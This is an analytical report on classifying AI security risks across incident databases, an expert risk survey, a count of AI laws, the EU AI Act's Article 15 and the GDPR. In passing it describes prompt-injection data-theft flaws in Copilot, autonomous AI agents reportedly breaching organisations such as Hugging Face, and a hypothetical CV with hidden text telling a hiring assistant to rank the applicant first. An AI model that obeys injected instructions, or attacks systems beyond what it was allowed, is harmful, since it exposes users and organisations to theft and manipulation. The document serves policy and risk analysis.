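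EchoLeak has a CVE number, and the AI Incident Database keeps a news article about it as *Report 5307*. Because researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, it fits the database's definition of an issue better than its definition of an incident. The OECD's monitor, which lists hazards as well as incidents, includes a similar flaw from 2026. Its entry, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), describes how a specially made web link could use prompt injection to steal emails and authentication codes. The security company Varonis found the flaw, and Microsoft patched it. A count of entries in the OECD's monitor will therefore include some flaws that a count of harms would leave out.

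Some events in the security domain involve no special AI technique. ISACA, an association for IT professionals, illustrates MIT's privacy and security domain with a 2025 case in which the password "123456" protected millions of job applications. A stronger password would have helped whether or not the recruitment system used AI. An increase in such cases would reflect carelessness at companies more than adversarial examples or prompt injection.

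### When the AI system is the attacker

AI agents can also attack other people's computers. OECD's *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* (2026) says that AI systems doubled the discovery of software flaws compared with 2025, and that hackers, including autonomous AI agents, breached organisations such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. This summary is weak evidence about what any one agent did, because an AI system wrote it and it combines a general trend with particular breaches.

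The event is still a useful test of the security category. It could be called an "AI security incident", but the category covers attacks on AI systems, and here the agent carried out the attack. If a person told the agent to break in, the MIT scheme would put the breach under misuse, in the subdomain for cyberattacks. If the agent broke in against its developer's wishes, the breach would fit better under AI pursuing its own goals. If an outsider had used prompt injection to take control of the agent, there would be two attacks, one on the agent and one by it, and only the first would clearly belong under security.

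Hugging Face distributes models, so an intruder there might be able to steal or alter them. Altering a model would be a supply chain attack on everyone who later downloaded it, including the building-supply firm if it used that model. Stealing a customer list would be an ordinary data breach. The headline could be the same in both cases, so a coder would need to know what the intruder did after getting in.

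These distinctions affect trends as well as single entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, an older summary of the tracker, found few cyberattacks among the incidents caused by malicious actors in the preceding three years. If agents now carry out more cyberattacks, a database with one category per incident might record the increase under misuse, loss of control or security, depending on how much each news report revealed about who instructed the agents.

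## What expert surveys and counts of laws show

Incident records cover only harm that has already happened and been reported. Researchers have also surveyed experts to estimate what attacks on AI might do in the next few years, and counted laws and other official documents to find out which risks lawmakers address. One large survey and one large count use the MIT categories, so readers can compare each project's results for security with its results for privacy and robustness.

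### How the experts rated each risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 risks in the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the others responded. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

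For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new protections against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

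The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | A contained breach of basic data at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people identifiable |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people identifiable |
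| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people affected |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or a global loss of privacy |

Under the instructions published by MIT FutureTech, a research group behind the study, an event that does several kinds of harm counts at the level of the most severe one. For example, a stranger who steals the payroll file of a building-supply firm's sixty staff does minor harm to privacy. If the thief then uses the bank details to take $2 million, the event counts as substantial harm.

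Experts were asked how likely each level of harm is "to occur", which could mean the worst single event or the total over five years. One expert, commenting on false information, added up yearly losses from scams. The choice could matter a great deal for attacks on AI. For example, a million $20,000 thefts a year would total $100 billion over five years, which would count as catastrophic, although each theft would count as minor.

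### What they concluded about security

The table compares security with the privacy and robustness categories and with subdomain 4.2, which covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons.

| | Security (2.2) | Privacy (2.1) | Robustness (7.3) | Cyberattacks and weapons (4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with relevant knowledge | 103 | 106 | 127 | 84 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | About 5–18% | About 5–18% | About 5–18% | 21% |
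| Chance with pragmatic mitigations | 5–10% | 5–10% | 5–10% | 12% |

The ranges follow from the study's overall results. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%. None of those five are in the first three columns. Mitigations lowered the four most affected risks by 8 to 10 percentage points and the others by no more than that, so security can't have started much above 18%.

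The experts therefore thought attacks that use AI were more likely to cause catastrophe than attacks on AI systems. When asked for their three greatest concerns, they also picked cyberattacks and weapons most often, with 26.8% of experts choosing them. Security was not among the top five risks by that measure or by average severity. However, the top five severity scores were all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so the experts may consider a risk just outside the top five almost as serious.

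A chance of 5% to 10% is still alarming for harm on this scale, but the figure is an average of personal judgements. An average of 8% could mean that a hundred experts all said 8%, or that ten said 80% and ninety said zero. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. They also note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. A reluctance to give very small numbers may partly explain why no risk fell below 5%, even with mitigations.

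In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts rated how vulnerable fourteen sectors of the economy are to each risk. They rated finance and insurance highly vulnerable to AI security flaws and to failures of AI systems in general, the domain that contains robustness. The information sector (which includes publishing and telecommunications) and health care stood out for privacy risks, and national security stood out for cyberattacks and weapons. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the results.

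The experts surveyed thought that companies providing computing power, cloud services or data were fairly safe from most AI risks, except security flaws, cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, and environmental harm. In this respect, security is more like cyberattacks than privacy, which makes sense because an attacker may target the hardware or cloud service directly.

For nearly all 24 risks, the experts gave most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert disagreed about security, arguing that the vulnerability lies in the whole AI system and that whoever deploys it should protect it. This objection is reasonable. In the case of our building-supply firm, the developer can train the model to resist malicious emails, but only the firm can decide whether an assistant that reads strangers' emails should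 also be able to open the payroll file.

Another expert questioned the finding that users are highly vulnerable to attacks on AI. This person argued that attackers target developers and deployers, even if users suffer most of the harm. The study's definition of vulnerability combines exposure to a risk with how badly someone would be hurt, so a single score can't separate the two.

### Whether they kept attacks on AI apart from attacks with AI

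The experts saw the MIT repository's definitions, which separate attacks on AI from attacks that use AI. Their comments suggest that some of them did not consistently keep the two apart.

Saeri and colleagues published five comments on security. One describes criminals using AI tools to write malicious code, find weaknesses in IT services and personalise their attacks, all of which belong under cyberattacks. Its writer was answering a question about top concerns, for which each expert could choose three risks, and may have had more than one category in mind. Another expert listed cyberattacks and weapons as a top concern but wrote about phishing and cloned voices, which fit better under fraud.

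Some experts also mention attacks on AI when commenting on other risks. One cites jailbreaks as a reason toxic content will persist, and another brings up prompt injection while discussing the loss of a shared reality. Because an attack can cause toxic content, some of the harm from attacks may be counted under other headings, or under two headings at once.

The published comments are a selection, so they can't show how common the mixing was, but even a little could affect the averages. Suppose four-fifths of the security panel think only of attacks on AI and put the chance of catastrophe at 7%, while the other fifth think of cyberattacks and weapons and put it at 21%. The average for security would then be 9.8%, and about two-fifths of that would come from a different risk.

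The comments also give some support to the argument that security and privacy belong together because they share remedies. Suggested protections for both include digitally signing software components, so that users can detect tampering, and preparing a plan for breaches. One expert also treated the two as a single concern because exposed data and weak systems both help people commit fraud or spread misinformation.

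### Who the experts were

Saeri and colleagues required respondents to have at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They invited 826 people from their own database and through other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other respondents must have nominated themselves through a public form or come through professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. About 79% of respondents who gave a region were in Europe or North America.

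Each expert rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, which makes the ratings better informed but harder to compare. The 103 people who rated security differ from the 84 who rated cyberattacks and weapons, although some people will be in both groups. If security specialists are unusually cautious or unusually alarmed, the difference between two risks' ratings may partly reflect who rated them. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone saw all 24 risks, but that also means most answers about security came from people who don't claim to know the subject.

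The study is therefore better evidence of how specialists see the risks than of how likely the harms are. It gives some support to treating attacks on AI as serious and to keeping them separate from attacks that use AI. The panel rated the two differently, even though some members seem to have confused them.

### What a count of laws measures

AGORA is a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI, kept by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to record which of the 24 risks each of more than 950 documents covers. They chose the model after a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Governance failure (rules and oversight that don't keep up with AI) was the most widely covered risk, followed by security.

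The MIT AI Risk Initiative later repeated the exercise with over 1,000 documents, using a copy of the collection from 23 March 2026. This time security came first:

| Place | Pilot | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Governance failure | Security |
| 2 | Security | Governance failure |
| 3 | Lack of transparency | Robustness |
| 4 | – | Privacy |
| 5 | – | Lack of transparency |

The top risk may have changed because the collection had grown or because a small difference in coding swapped two risks that were close together, not necessarily because lawmakers became more interested in security. Security's high place in both rounds is more informative than its exact rank.

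Six documents provide little evidence that a model codes any one category accurately. Even if it judged security correctly in all six, and the six were a random sample, its true accuracy could be as low as about 61% (the lower limit with 95% confidence). The Initiative is still carrying out a fuller validation, but has already found that the model tends to count documents as covering a risk when they merely contain language about governance. This probably inflates the figure for governance failure most, but a bill that mentions "secure and trustworthy AI" in passing could also be counted as covering security.

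Most of the documents are proposals from the US government, mainly at federal level, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the rest of the world is doing. It is also weak evidence of what companies have to do, because a bill to have an agency study data poisoning, a voluntary standard, and a law with fines can each add one to the count for security. The count is more useful when users filter the project's dashboard for documents that have been enacted or that cover a risk well. But even an enacted law may place its duties on a government department and not on anyone who builds or sells AI.

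Coverage in these documents doesn't closely follow the experts' ratings. Power centralisation, the concentration of wealth and control in a few hands through AI, is among the five most severe risks in the Delphi study but among the five least covered in AGORA. Environmental harm is also near the bottom of the count, although the experts gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is, whether technical or legal frameworks exist for it, and how easily it fits existing regulatory ideas. Security has all these advantages. Legislators can borrow terms and methods from decades of computer security, but they have much less to draw on for power centralisation.

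TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* similarly argues that recent policy favours risks that fit existing security frameworks. Its example is a US executive order on early government access to AI models, which followed reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws very quickly. But that concern is about attacks that use AI, not attacks on AI systems. Political interest in "AI security" may be growing without much attention to poisoned data or prompt injection, and a coder classifying documents by the word "security" alone could easily miss the difference.

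### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act and a bill that never gets a vote each add one to a count of documents. Article 15 of the Act is an example of a binding rule on attacks. It covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together and applies to "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI safety components in products such as machinery and medical devices.

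The main duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to stay at that level throughout its life. The instructions must state how accurate the system is.

For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that its biased outputs are used as data for later decisions.

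For cybersecurity, the system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of problem:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, or tampering with pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, defined as inputs designed to make the model err
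- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model

The building-supply firm's email assistant would not normally be high-risk, but it probably would be if the firm started using it to rank job applicants. The firm could then take on the provider's duties because it had changed the system's purpose. An applicant might hide text in a CV telling the assistant to rank them first. Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, but it seems to cover this attack because the hidden text is an input designed to make the model err. It is less certain that the article covers jailbreaks, because an employee who is allowed to use the assistant and gets it to break its rules is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

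The article uses intent to separate its rules on robustness from its rules on cybersecurity, but it sets out both together and makes the same company responsible for both. Under such a rule, the manufacturer of a self-driving car would have to deal with snow on a stop sign as a robustness problem and with stickers on the sign as a cybersecurity problem. This is close to the argument for grouping risks by their remedies.

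Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. A fixed limit would also have to specify a threat model and a number of attempts. What the article requires depends largely on the meaning of "appropriate", which technical standards are meant to spell out. The duty is still much stronger than a mention in a policy document, because a provider that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

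The Act as passed in 2024 applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. On that timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind any provider in December 2026. The delay needed formal adoption before 2 August 2026 to take effect in time, and the current consolidated text of the Act shows which dates apply.

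Another of the Act's security duties took effect earlier, on 2 August 2025. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. This duty fits the theft of a leading company's model better than Article 15 does, because it applies whether or not anyone uses the model for something high-risk.

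### Why privacy has its own law

The EU protects privacy mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers personal data whether or not AI is involved. Most of its duties, including keeping the data secure, fall on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Other rules limit why an organisation may collect data and how long it may keep them, and give people rights to see or delete what it holds. An organisation can break all of these other rules without being attacked.

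The GDPR also treats accidents and attacks more alike than Article 15 of the AI Act does, because its definition of a personal data breach includes both accidental and unlawful disclosure. If the firm's email assistant sends the payroll file to a stranger, the firm may have to notify the regulator whether the cause was a hidden instruction or a mistyped address. This applies even though the assistant isn't high-risk under the AI Act.

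Some attacks come under both the EU AI Act and the GDPR. Using carefully written questions to extract an applicant's medical details from a high-risk hiring system is a confidentiality attack under Article 15 of the AI Act and a personal data breach under the GDPR. If a rival copies the hiring model without learning anything about a person, only Article 15 is likely to apply. If the firm keeps rejected applicants' CVs for ten years without a good reason, it may break the GDPR even though its system is accurate, robust and secure.

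The EU therefore puts security beside robustness in one law and makes it part of data protection in another. The MIT repository, which pairs security with privacy, is closer to the second. The division also affects the count of documents, because AGORA collects only those that directly address AI. This excludes general data protection laws, so the count that ranks privacy fourth omits much of the law that protects it.
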